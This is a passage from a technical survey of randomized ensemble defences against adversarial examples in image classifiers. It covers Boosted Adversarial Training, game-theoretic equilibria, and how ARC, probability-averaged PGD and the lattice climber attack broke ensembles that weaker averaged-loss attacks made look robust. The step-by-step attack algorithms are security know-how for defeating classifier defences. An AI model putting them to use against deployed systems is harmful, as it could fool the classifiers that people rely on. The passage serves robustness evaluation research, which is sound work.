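| Above 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.279 | 0.242 | 0.309 | 0.315 |

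For an input between 0 and 0.5, the attacker can move it across the boundary and fool $h_1$, but $h_2$ then gives the right answer. The attack succeeds with probability 0.85 and incurs a penalty of 0.2, for a net gain of 0.65. For an input between 0.5 and 1, the attacker could move it into the strip where $h_2$ is wrong, but this would succeed with probability 0.15 and incur the same penalty, so the attacker leaves the input alone. The theorem requires $\alpha>1-\lambda$ so that fooling $h_2$ alone is not worth the penalty.

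If attacks carry no penalty, the attacker makes that move too, and the ensemble does slightly worse than $h_1$. No other ensemble could beat $h_1$ in this problem, because an attacker who shifts both classes by 0.5 towards each other makes them overlap so much that every classifier, randomized or not, misclassifies at least 30.9% of inputs.

The guarantee therefore depends on the penalty for perturbing inputs, and the range of permitted weights shrinks to nothing as $\lambda$ approaches zero. Pinot and colleagues cite the theorem as assurance that their trained ensemble is at least as robust as its first network. But in the experiments, an attacker using PGD faces no penalty for perturbations within the budget, and a trained network only approximates the best response that the theorem requires.

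### Training the two networks

Boosted Adversarial Training turns the theorem into a procedure:

1. Train $h_1$ by adversarial training, using PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.031.
2. Attack $h_1$ on every training picture and store the altered pictures.
3. Train $h_2$ in the ordinary way on the altered pictures with their correct labels.
4. Choose the probabilities by trying several values. Pinot and colleagues report results for 0.8 on $h_1$ and 0.2 on $h_2$.

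The name comes from boosting, a family of methods that train each new model on the mistakes of the earlier ones. The procedure can continue with a third network trained on pictures that fool the first two, and so on. But each further network depends on the probabilities already chosen, so the defender has to retrain it for every set of probabilities they want to try. Pinot and colleagues tested only pairs of networks.

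Both networks were wide residual networks with 28 layers. The table compares the pair with a single adversarially trained network of the same design. The PGD attack had a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm, and the Carlini–Wagner attack had a budget of 0.8 in the Euclidean norm. Both attacks ran for 100 steps.

| Dataset and defence | Clean pictures | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83% | 42% | 35% |
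| CIFAR-10, randomized pair | 80% | 55% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 58% | 26% | 22% |
| CIFAR-100, randomized pair | 56% | 40% | 38% |

On CIFAR-10, the pair gained 13 points under PGD and lost three on clean pictures; on CIFAR-100, it gained 14 and lost two. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the two defences tied at 60% with a budget of 0.4, but the pair led by 10 points at 0.6 and by 18 at 0.8. Whenever that attack's perturbation exceeded the budget, Pinot and colleagues discarded it and used the original picture. An attack designed to use the whole budget might have lowered accuracy further.

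The comparison also overstates how much the second network helps. Pinot and colleagues tried selecting $h_1$ from its training run by accuracy on clean pictures and by accuracy under attack. The single network in the table matches the one selected for clean accuracy, but the pair uses the one selected for accuracy under attack, which scored 77% on clean pictures and 46% under PGD. The pair scored 9 points higher than this first network under PGD and 3 points higher on clean pictures.

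### Why the test looked fair

Random defences had often looked robust only because the attacks on them were weak, and Pinot and colleagues designed their test to avoid this. Earlier evaluations estimated the average over the defence's randomness from samples, and too few samples can weaken an attack. A pair of networks has only two possible draws, with known probabilities, so the attacker can compute the average exactly at every step by running both networks. The tester can also compute the expected accuracy exactly.

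They also ran PGD from three random starting points, found that 200 steps did no better than 100, and checked that accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. They took this last result as proof that the defence did not mask gradients, but such checks cannot prove that.

Computing an average exactly removes sampling error, but the averaged quantity may still be a poor guide to the expected accuracy. According to the supplement by Pinot and colleagues, their PGD attack averaged the two networks' logits with weights 0.8 and 0.2 and followed the gradient of the resulting loss. (Averaged-loss PGD, a related attack used in other papers, computes each network's loss separately and then averages the losses.) Averaging logits is risky when one network's logits are much larger than the other's. If the logits of $h_2$ were five times as large as those of $h_1$, then $h_2$ would influence the attack more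 than $h_1$ despite its smaller weight. Pinot and colleagues noticed that the two networks' logits could differ greatly, so they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack once with averaged logits and once with averaged losses, and kept the more damaging result. They describe no second version for PGD.

Their own figures suggest that PGD made little use of $h_2$. An attacker who had never heard of $h_2$ could simply attack $h_1$ and reduce its accuracy to 46%. Even if $h_2$ then classified every picture correctly, the pair's accuracy would be at most

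$$0.8\times 46\%+0.2\times 100\%=56.8\%.$$

The attack on both networks reduced accuracy to 55%, less than two points below this ceiling. Pinot and colleagues also report a pair built on the network chosen for clean accuracy. That network's accuracy under PGD was 42%, and the pair's was 52%. If the weights were the same, the ceiling for this pair was 53.6%, so its accuracy was again less than two points below the ceiling.

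If no attack can push $h_1$ below 46%, the pair's accuracy cannot fall below $0.8\times46\%$, or about 37%, so the reported figures are compatible with a true robust accuracy anywhere from 37% to 55%. Where it falls in that range depends on whether one perturbation can fool both networks. $h_2$ was never trained against attacks aimed at itself. Dbouk and Shanbhag later used a new attack to show that such ensembles are more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network.

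### When the attacker also randomizes

The theorem of Pinot and colleagues does not cover the case where attacks carry no penalty and the attacker can also randomize. Meunier, Scetbon, Pinot and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*.

The paper begins with a small example on a line. Half of the inputs are labelled negative and lie at 0. The other half are labelled positive and are split equally between $-1$ and $+1$. The attacker can move each input by at most 1. The classifier $f_1$ labels inputs positive only to the left of $-1/2$, and $f_2$ only to the right of $+1/2$. Each misclassifies a quarter of the inputs without an attack and all of them under attack.

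If the defender draws $f_1$ or $f_2$ with equal probability, the attacker can still fool both on every positive input by moving it to 0. For a negative input, the attacker must choose between moving it to $-1$, which fools only $f_1$, and moving it to $+1$, which fools only $f_2$. The adversarial risk therefore falls from 1 to $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$.

If the attacker always moved negative inputs to $+1$, the defender could switch to $f_1$ alone and reduce the risk to 1/2. If the attacker instead flips a coin for each negative input, neither player can gain by changing strategy. This is a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. It depends on limiting the defender to $f_1$ and $f_2$, since a classifier that always outputs "negative" would have an adversarial risk of 1/2.

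The main theorem extends the idea to any set of classifiers, provided that the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition. Let $\mu$ be the defender's probability distribution over classifiers $f$, and let $Q$ be a distribution of attacked inputs that the attacker can produce by moving each original input, perhaps at random, within the budget. Then

$$\inf_\mu\,\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]=\max_Q\,\inf_\mu\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

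with $f$ drawn from $\mu$ and $(x,y)$ from $Q$. On the left, the attacker knows the defender's distribution before choosing an attack. On the right, the attacker commits first and the defender adapts. Both orders give the same value, so neither player benefits from moving second as long as both can randomize.

The defender can therefore always come as close as desired to a mixed equilibrium. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers, or if the full set of classifiers satisfies further technical conditions. A random attack on a fixed randomized ensemble is no stronger than the best deterministic attack, so the attacker needs randomness only when it must commit before the defender does.

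The theorem guarantees only that a randomized ensemble's lowest possible risk is no higher than that of the best single classifier. Meunier and colleagues note that an optimal deterministic classifier exists when the classes are far enough apart.

They also derived a way to find the best probabilities for a fixed set of members. The adversarial risk is a convex function of these probabilities, so a program can improve them by repeatedly finding the best attack on the current ensemble and shifting probability away from the members with high loss under that attack. But finding the best attack is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

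For neural networks, they replaced the best attack with ten steps of averaged-loss PGD. In each round, they attacked the current ensemble on a batch of images and trained one randomly chosen member on the result. They also updated the probabilities periodically. Unlike $h_2$ in Boosted Adversarial Training, every member trained on attacks against the whole ensemble throughout.

On CIFAR-10, ensembles of several ResNet-18 networks gained only a little over one percentage point of robust accuracy compared with a single adversarially trained network, without losing clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long for two networks and twelve times for four. Meunier and colleagues considered the experiments too computationally demanding to support precise conclusions. Their final test used a stronger version of PGD with two kinds of loss and five restarts, but it still followed the gradient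 of the average loss, so the reliability of the small gain depends on how strong that attack is.

### Keeping the choice secret

In the mixed equilibrium, the attacker may know the probabilities but must not know which classifier will answer. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum estimated the value of this secrecy in a related game in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). Their attacker could not see the defender's network and had to prepare examples on a substitute. Both players chose between an ordinary network and a defended one, such as one trained adversarially. The game used average results from nine attacks and 181 models.

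The table gives the defender's error rate on ImageNet for one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM.

| Attacker's substitute | Defender uses an ordinary network | Defender uses a defended network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender always uses the defended network and announces this, the attacker uses a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%. At the mixed equilibrium, the defender uses the ordinary network 21.5% of the time, and the error rate is 36.07% whichever substitute the attacker picks. The defender could therefore publish these probabilities without raising the error rate, as long as each random choice stayed secret.

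Randomizing saves only 0.34 points here, but the ordinary network is a poor defence, and other pairs of networks might complement each other better. Across the nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Fenaux and colleagues found that the defender lost between 0 and 1.04 points when the choice was revealed. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10, where the defender did best by always using the defended network.

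## The attack that defeated the two-network ensemble

The published tests showed only that the randomized pair built by Pinot and colleagues had a robust accuracy between 37% and 55%, depending on how often one perturbation can fool both networks. In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained pairs by the same recipe and attacked them with a method designed for ensembles with a few known members. On most datasets, the pairs were less robust than their first network alone. The earlier figures were too high because averaged-loss PGD can return a perturbation that fools no member when another would fool one, even in an ensemble of two linear classifiers.

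### A higher loss but a weaker attack

Suppose each input is a point $(x_1,x_2)$ on a plane, and the ensemble picks one of two classifiers with equal probability:

$$f_1(x)=x_1+0.8,\qquad f_2(x)=x_2+0.8.$$

A positive score corresponds to the label "positive". The input is the origin, its true label is positive, and the attacker may move it a distance of at most 1.

Both classifiers are correct at the origin. The attacker can fool $f_1$ by pushing $x_1$ below $-0.8$, or $f_2$ by pushing $x_2$ below $-0.8$. Fooling both requires moving past $(-0.8,-0.8)$, which is 1.13 from the origin and outside the budget. The best attack therefore fools only one classifier and reduces expected accuracy to 50%.

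Averaged-loss PGD looks for the point with the largest value of

$$\tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{-f_1(x)}\big)+\tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{-f_2(x)}\big).$$

| Point | Score of $f_1$ | Score of $f_2$ | Average loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 100% |
| (−0.707, −0.707) | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.648 | 100% |
| (−1, 0) | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.585 | 50% |

The average loss is highest on the diagonal, where the attacker has used the whole budget to weaken both scores without flipping either. A tester would therefore record a robust accuracy of 100%, when the true value is 50%. More steps would not help, because the diagonal point is the maximum. Even an attack that started at $(-1,0)$, where $f_1$ is wrong, would follow the gradient along the edge of the permitted disc towards the diagonal, and $f_1$ would become correct again on the way.

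Sampling error plays no part here, because the attack computes the average over both members exactly.

Randomization does help in this example. Either classifier alone would have a robust accuracy of zero, and choosing between them at random raises it to 50%. The flawed attack makes this gain of 50 percentage points look like 100. *Adversarial Robustness Through Randomization and Some More* (Gnecco Heredia, 2024) compares such a pair to the game of matching pennies, in which a player who picks heads or tails at random loses only half the time.

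The example depends on the scores being small. If both scores were ten times as large, every label would stay the same, but the average loss would be 1.06 at $(-1,0)$ and 0.33 on the diagonal, so the attack would choose the better point. But with large scores, a single very confident mistake can dominate the average, so the average loss does not reliably indicate expected accuracy at either scale.

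### Attacking a classifier that is not in the ensemble

Dbouk and Shanbhag analysed this problem for any ensemble of linear classifiers with two classes. Member $i$ has the score $f_i(x)=w_i^\top x+b_i$ and the ensemble draws it with probability $\alpha_i$. With $y=\pm1$ for the true label, the gradient of the average loss is

$$g=-y\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the probability that member $i$ gives to the wrong label at the current point.

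A single linear classifier with weights $\sum_i\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i$ would give a gradient in the same direction. Dbouk and Shanbhag call this an auxiliary classifier. They prove that each step of averaged-loss PGD against the ensemble is identical to a step of ordinary PGD against an auxiliary classifier, whose weights can change between steps as the $\lambda_i$ change. In the example, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ both equal 0.31 at the origin, so the auxiliary weights are proportional to $(1,1)$. The attack then moves the input in a direction that lowers $x_1+x_2$, although neither member uses that sum.

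The factor $\lambda_i$ also misdirects the attack. At $(-1,0)$, it is 0.55 for $f_1$, which already misclassifies the input, and 0.31 for $f_2$, which still classifies it correctly. Making $f_1$ more wrong increases the average loss but does not help the attack.

They call an attack *consistent* if it always finds a perturbation that lowers expected accuracy when one exists within the budget and every member classifies the clean input correctly. A consistent attack need not find the best perturbation. Averaged-loss PGD is not consistent. Their proof uses two equally likely classifiers with opposite weights, $w$ and $-w$, and the same positive bias, so any move that lowers one score raises the other by the same amount. If the attack starts where the two scores are equal, the gradients cancel and it never moves, even though the budget is twice what it needs to fool either member.

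That counterexample proves the theorem, but it requires an unlucky start. Along the direction of $w$, the average loss is lowest at the point of equal scores, so an attack that starts slightly to one side moves away from that point and succeeds. Random starting points would solve the problem there, but not in the example with $x_1+0.8$ and $x_2+0.8$, where small gradient steps lead to the diagonal from practically every starting point.

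Before anyone proposed the two-network defence, Perdomo and Singer (2019) had warned in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective.

### ARC attacks one member at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag named their own attack ARC, for "Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers". For linear members it works as follows:

1. Start with no perturbation and sort the members by probability, the most likely first.
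2. For the next member, compute the distance $\zeta_i$ from the clean input to the member's boundary and the direction $g_i$ of the shortest route there.
3. Add a multiple of $g_i$ to the current perturbation $\delta$ and rescale the result to use the whole budget.
4. Compute the ensemble's expected accuracy under this candidate. Keep the candidate if accuracy does not rise, and otherwise return to the previous perturbation.
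5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every member has had one turn.

In the Euclidean norm, the distance is $\zeta_i=|f_i(x)|/\|w_i\|$ and the candidate is

$$\hat\delta=\epsilon\,\frac{\delta+\beta g_i}{\|\delta+\beta g_i\|},\qquad \beta=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon-\zeta_i}\left|\frac{y\,w_i^\top\delta}{\|w_i\|}+\zeta_i\right|+\rho .$$

This value of $\beta$ applies from the second member on, if the member's boundary is within reach ($\zeta_i<\epsilon$). It is large enough for the candidate to fool member $i$ whatever the earlier perturbation was. The small constant $\rho$, set to $0.05\epsilon$, pushes the input just past the boundary.

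In the example, ARC starts with $f_1$ and moves to $(-1,0)$, which lowers expected accuracy to 50%. For $f_2$, the formula gives $\beta=5\times0.8+0.05=4.05$. The candidate is $(-1,-4.05)$ scaled down to length 1, or about $(-0.24,-0.97)$. This point fools $f_2$ but no longer fools $f_1$. Accuracy stays at 50%, so ARC keeps the candidate, and its final figure of 50% is correct. If the ensemble drew $f_1$ 90% of the time, the same candidate would raise accuracy from 10% to 90%, and ARC would reject it.

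ARC is consistent for linear members. If some perturbation within the budget fools a member, that member's boundary must be closer than $\epsilon$ to the input, so ARC's candidate for it will succeed. ARC never accepts a candidate that raises the ensemble's accuracy, so later steps cannot undo this success. The theorem does not guarantee that ARC finds the most damaging perturbation.

For neural networks, ARC is a heuristic. Their decision boundaries are curved, so ARC approximates each network as linear around the current point. For each wrong class, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between that class's logit and the predicted class's logit by the norm of the gap's gradient. It then steps towards the nearest wrong class, limiting the step's size and keeping the total perturbation within the budget. Because the approximation holds only near the current point,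 ARC goes through all the members repeatedly.

No theorem guarantees that this version finds a perturbation whenever one exists. However, ARC still checks every candidate against the real networks, and the expected accuracy of a few networks can be computed exactly. An attacker can therefore lower the accuracy to the value ARC reports, and the true robust accuracy is equal to that value or lower.

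Checking every wrong class takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, checking only the four wrong classes with the highest logits reduced the time for a full test from 50 minutes to under four minutes. Measured accuracy rose only from 17.32% to 17.45%.

### The pairs under attack

For their pairs, Dbouk and Shanbhag chose the sampling probabilities that gave the highest accuracy under averaged-loss PGD, which put about 90% on the first network. The table gives robust accuracy in the maximum norm. The budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others. (SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.)

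| Dataset and network | First network alone, PGD | First network alone, ARC | Pair, averaged-loss PGD | Pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 42.36% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 18.36% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55% | 49.01% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 21.03% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

On CIFAR-10, the second network appeared to add 15 points of robustness under averaged-loss PGD. ARC lowered the pair's accuracy by 20 points, leaving it 5 points below the first network's own accuracy under PGD. On ImageNet, an apparent gain of 11.6 points became a loss of 4.8 under ARC. Four other architectures gave similar results on CIFAR-10, with drops of 14 to 15 points. With Euclidean budgets, the drops on CIFAR-10 were smaller, between 4 and 14 points, but the pair was still less accurate than the single network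 in every case.

Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that randomized ensembles are more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network. Their main comparison overstates the difference because they attacked the pair with ARC and the single network with PGD, which is slightly weaker than ARC even against single networks. When ARC attacks both, the pair trails by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet, and leads by 3 on SVHN.

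The second network's own robustness shows that the earlier figures could not have been right. PGD fooled it on every CIFAR-10 test picture, so its robust accuracy was zero. Suppose an attacker runs PGD on each network separately and keeps the more damaging result for each picture. On the 54.34% of pictures where PGD fools the first network, the pair is right at most 10% of the time. On the other 45.66%, the attacker fools the second network instead, and the pair is right at most 90% of the time. With sampling probabilities of exactly 0.9 and 0.1, the pair's robust accuracy is at most

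$$0.9\times45.66\%+0.1\times54.34\%=46.5\%.$$

The ensemble therefore could not have come close to the claimed 61.10%. This calculation requires only a test of the second network by itself, not ARC. If the second network of Pinot and colleagues was equally fragile, the same argument limits their published pair to 47.6% instead of 55%, compared with 46% for its first network.

ARC was still needed to test whether the pair kept a smaller advantage. The same calculation for ImageNet gives a ceiling of 29.5%, five percentage points above the first network's accuracy under PGD. ARC reduced the pair's accuracy to 19.54%, so it must have found a perturbation that fooled both networks on many pictures. Dbouk and Shanbhag show three ImageNet pictures on which averaged-loss PGD fooled neither network and ARC fooled both.

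On SVHN, the calculation reveals a weakness in ARC itself. The first network's accuracy under ARC was 49.01%, so the pair's robust accuracy can be at most 49.2%, but the pair scored 52.01% when ARC attacked it. At most 0.2 points of the pair's three-point lead can be real, and the rest is an artefact of an incomplete attack.

The second network seemed useful because it was trained to classify adversarial examples made for the first, and it does this very well. An attacker who targets only the first network never exploits the second network's weaknesses. Averaged-loss PGD was even less effective than attacking only the first network when the ensemble selected that network with probability 0.8 or more.

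### Stronger versions of the wrong attack

Evaluators often strengthen PGD by running it from several random starting points and keeping the best result, but this slightly weakened the attack on the CIFAR-10 pair.

| Attack on the ResNet-20 pair | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged-loss PGD | 61.10% | 69.21% |
| With a random start | 62.80% | 69.28% |
| With 10 random restarts | 62.95% | 70.14% |
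| ARC | 40.71% | 55.44% |

Restarts make PGD better at maximizing the average loss, which does not match the attacker's goal. PGD keeps the perturbation with the highest average loss across restarts, so in the linear example it would discard $(-1,0)$, with a loss of 0.585, in favour of the diagonal point, with a loss of 0.648.

ARC also beat averaged-loss PGD for every budget and number of steps that Dbouk and Shanbhag tried, and it remained stronger when they varied the sampling probabilities. As they changed those probabilities, the pair's accuracy under ARC was always highest when the defender used only the first network.

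Dbouk and Shanbhag attributed averaged-loss PGD to Pinot and colleagues, who had averaged the logits instead and reported that this was more efficient. The error does not affect the result, because Dbouk and Shanbhag tested both versions and found little or no difference. They also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack with averaged losses and with averaged logits. ARC beat all of these attacks, by about 20 points when the first network's probability was between 0.5 and 0.9.

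### Members that resist each other's adversarial examples

Other training methods, such as DVERGE (Yang and colleagues, 2020), try to give an ensemble's members different weaknesses so that adversarial examples made for one member don't fool the rest. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three published DVERGE networks for CIFAR-10 and chose among them with equal probability. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the other two, but none of those made for itself.

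This ensemble kept 43.36% accuracy under averaged-loss PGD with a budget of 8/255, roughly as much as an adversarially trained network of the same design. Its accuracy fell to 14.88% under ARC.

If a perturbation could fool only one of the three networks at a time, the ensemble would keep close to two-thirds of its accuracy. Its accuracy under attack is 14.88%, which means that an average of only 0.45 networks out of three classify each picture correctly. Perturbations that fool two or three networks at once are therefore common, even though a perturbation computed on one network rarely transfers to another. A transfer test uses perturbations computed without considering the other networks, but a white-box attacker has no reason to ignore them.

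Training for diversity can make an ensemble look more robust under a flawed test. Some methods push the members' gradients in different directions, which makes them more likely to cancel when an attack averages them. The measured accuracy then rises even if perturbations within the budget can still fool several members. Dbouk and Shanbhag found a large gap between the two attacks for TRS, another method that encourages different gradients.

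The gap was much smaller when every member was adversarially trained. The eight networks in this test were trained independently and sampled with equal probability. Under ARC, robust accuracy grew with the number of members, but by less than three points even with all eight.

### An independent break

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, also defeated the pair and presented their work at the same conference as Dbouk and Shanbhag. They kept PGD but averaged the probabilities that the networks give to the correct label, instead of the logits:

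$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;-\log\big(\alpha\,p_1(x+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,p_2(x+\delta)\big).$$

They trained a pair of nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10 by the recipe of Pinot and colleagues.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 79.08% |
| Adversarial examples made for the first network only | 54.60% |
| PGD with averaged logits | 60.72% |
| PGD with averaged probabilities | 37.37% |
| Single adversarially trained network, PGD | 45.08% |

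The original attack used both networks but was still 6 points less effective than one that ignored the second network. Any evaluator should have recognized from this result that something was wrong with the original attack. Under the new attack, the pair's accuracy fell to almost 8 points below that of a single adversarially trained network.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the difference arises because the attack combined the networks' logits, while the defence combines their final predictions. Averaging the probabilities also makes the attack concentrate on whichever network still classifies the input correctly.

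Averaging probabilities is not consistent either. In the linear example, the average probability of the correct label is 0.523 on the diagonal and 0.570 at $(-1,0)$, so this attack would also choose the diagonal and fool neither classifier. With scores ten times as large, the values would be 0.717 and 0.559, and the attack would correctly choose $(-1,0)$. It may therefore work better against networks with confident outputs. Still, two groups trained their own pairs of networks, attacked them in different ways and got the same result, so an error in either attack is unlikely to explain it.

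### The lattice climber attack

ARC can miss a perturbation that fools several members together because it attacks them one at a time. The linear example shows this when 0.8 is replaced with 0.6 in both classifiers. The point $(-0.6,-0.6)$ is then only 0.85 from the origin, so the attacker can fool both classifiers at once and reduce accuracy to zero. Averaged-loss PGD does this by reaching the diagonal point $(-0.707,-0.707)$, where both scores are now negative. ARC moves first to $(-1,0)$ and then to about $(-0.54,-0.84)$, which fools only $f_2$ and leaves measured accuracy at 50%.

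Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2023) proposed the lattice climber attack in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* to handle both cases. They published fuller experiments in *Lattice Climber Attack* (2025). In tests with two linear classifiers, they found that averaged-loss PGD did better at some angles between the classifiers and ARC did better at others.

They describe an attack by the set of members it fools, and distinguish three standards:

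- An *effective* attack raises the expected error whenever any perturbation within the budget can do so. This is essentially the consistency of Dbouk and Shanbhag.
- A *maximal* attack fools a set of members to which no perturbation within the budget could add another.
- An *optimal* attack achieves the highest possible expected error.

Suppose an ensemble has four equally likely members, and the largest sets that one perturbation can fool are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4} and {3, 4}. An effective attack might fool only member 2 and leave an accuracy of 75%. A maximal attack might end with {3, 4} and leave 50%. Only an optimal attack is certain to find {1, 2, 3} and leave 25%. The attack is named after the diagram of all such sets, a kind of lattice, which it climbs from smaller sets to larger ones.

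The optimum is hard to find even for linear members. Each member is wrong on one side of its boundary, and the attacker wants a point on the wrong side of as many boundaries as possible. Meunier and colleagues based their NP-hardness result on this case, which amounts to finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on a set of points. Perdomo and Singer show that the problem becomes manageable if the number of linear members is small and fixed. With $k$ classes and $n$ members, there are $k^n$ combinations of labels to check. For ten classes, that is 100 combinations with two members and 100 million with eight.

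Gnecco Heredia and colleagues therefore settled for maximality. Their attack keeps a pool of members that it can fool together:

1. Start with an empty pool and sort the members, usually by probability.
2. Add the next member to the pool.
3. Run PGD to look for a perturbation that fools every member of the pool.
4. If PGD succeeds, keep the perturbation and the new member. If it fails, remove the new member and return to the previous perturbation.
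5. Continue until every member has had a turn.

PGD minimizes the sum of $\max(y f_i(x+\delta),0)$ over the pool, a loss that Perdomo and Singer had used for this purpose. A member adds nothing to the loss once it is wrong, so the attack then works only on the members that are still correct. For linear members the sum is convex, and PGD with suitable settings finds a perturbation that fools the whole pool if one exists. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use this to prove that the attack is maximal. With two linear members taken in order of probability, it is also optimal.

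The pool is essential. If PGD minimized the same sum over both members of the original example, it would again end on the diagonal, where the sum is 0.186, rather than at the point where $f_1$ is about to flip, where the sum is 0.2. The lattice climber fools $f_1$ first, tries to add $f_2$ and fails, and so keeps the perturbation that fools $f_1$.

| Expected accuracy in the linear example | Boundaries 0.8 away | Boundaries 0.6 away |
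|---|---|---|
| Averaged-loss PGD | 100% | 0% |
| ARC | 50% | 50% |
| Lattice climber | 50% | 0% |
| Best possible attack | 50% | 0% |

The guarantee does not hold for neural networks because their loss is not convex. For these networks, the attack targets the wrong class with the highest logit, keeps any perturbation that raises the ensemble's expected error, and resets the pool to the networks that this perturbation fools.

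Gnecco Heredia and colleagues tested it on published CIFAR-10 ensembles with a maximum-norm budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. All the networks in the table are ResNet-20s with equal or similar roles in their ensemble. GAL trains ensemble members to have gradients in different directions.

| Ensemble | Averaged-loss PGD | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 DVERGE networks | 39.2% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
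| 8 DVERGE networks | 31.7% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| 3 adversarially trained networks | 47.2% | 47.7% | 42.4% |
| 8 adversarially trained networks | 47.5% | 50.3% | 44.3% |
| 5 networks trained by margin boosting | 46.3% | 46.7% | 41.5% |
| 3 GAL networks | 14.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 8 GAL networks | 3.9% | 11.7% | 15.9% |

The three DVERGE networks kept 5.8% accuracy under ARC, whereas Dbouk and Shanbhag had measured 14.88%. The later test allowed ARC up to 200 rounds instead of 20 and averaged over three separately trained ensembles, so the earlier figure was probably still too high. The lattice climber reduced accuracy to 1.9%.

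On the ensembles that used adversarial training, the lattice climber lowered accuracy by an average of 4.9 points more than ARC, and the smallest gap was 3.8 points. Extra computation does not explain this lead, since on five-member ensembles the lattice climber used at most 750 gradients per picture, while ARC could use up to 4,000 and averaged-loss PGD up to 2,500 in each of its five restarts. Averaged-loss PGD was slightly stronger than ARC on the adversarially trained ensembles in the table, so ARC is not always the better test.

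Averaged-loss PGD was the strongest attack on the eight GAL networks, beating the lattice climber by 12 points, and on ensembles trained with ADP, another diversity method. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues suggest that following the average gradient for many steps works well on these ensembles because one perturbation can fool all the members together. An evaluator can't tell in advance whether this holds for a given ensemble, but can run all three attacks and keep the most damaging perturbation for each picture. The resulting accuracy can't be higher than under the strongest of the three attacks alone.

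## Ensembles trained to be sampled: what randomization can gain

In the pairs that ARC defeated, the second network had no robustness of its own, so those results don't show what sampling could achieve with better members. In 2023, a year after publishing ARC, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when choosing randomly between two networks beats using the better one alone, and used the answer to design a training method called BARRE. On CIFAR-10, BARRE's ensembles were 3.4 to 5.4 percentage points more robust under ARC than a single adversarially trained network.

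### When a second network helps

With two networks, every input falls into one of five groups, depending on what the attacker can do within the perturbation budget. The attacker counts as able to fool a network on any input that the network misclassifies without an attack. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of drawing the first network. The last column gives a made-up example of the share of inputs in each group.

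| What the attacker can do | Attacker's success rate | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either network, but never both at once | the larger of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ | 0.3 |
| Fool both with one perturbation | 1 | 0.2 |
| Fool only the first | $\alpha$ | 0 |
| Fool only the second | $1-\alpha$ | 0.1 |
| Fool neither | 0 | 0.4 |

The adversarial risk is the average of the success rates, weighted by the shares. The first network alone has a risk of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the second has 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6.

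Suppose the defender starts with only the first network and gradually shifts probability to the second. On inputs in the top row, the attacker targets whichever network is more likely to answer, so the attack succeeds less often as the probabilities become more equal. This gain is proportional to the top row's share, 0.3. The shift also does harm because the second network is weaker, and this harm is proportional to the difference between the two risks, 0.1. Shifts of equal size have the same net effect until both networks are equally likely. Beyond that point, the attacker targets the second network on the top-row inputs, and any further shift only does harm. The defender's best choice is therefore either equal probabilities or no mixing.

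Dbouk and Shanbhag prove this in general. Write $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ for the two risks and $p$ for the share of inputs in the top row. Sampling beats both networks exactly when

$$p>|\eta_1-\eta_2|,$$

and the best probabilities are then one half each, with a risk of

$$\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-p).$$

In the example, this is ½(0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3) = 0.4. If $p$ were only 0.05 and the two risks stayed the same, equal sampling would give a risk of 0.525, which is worse than using the first network alone.

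The theorem shows two problems with Boosted Adversarial Training. An unequal mixture can never be the only optimum. Dbouk and Shanbhag had to put 90% of the sampling probability on the first network to do best under averaged-loss PGD, which was therefore a sign that the attack was misleading.

The other problem is that an attacker can fool the second network on every input. This means $\eta_2=1$, so the share $p$ has to exceed $1-\eta_1$, the first network's robust accuracy, which was 46% for the 2020 pair. The attacker could fool the first network on the other 54% of pictures, and on about six-sevenths of those, there would have to be no perturbation that fools both networks.

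### Bounds for larger ensembles

For $M$ members with risks in rising order, $\eta_1\le\dots\le\eta_M$, the risk $\eta(\alpha)$ of a randomized ensemble satisfies

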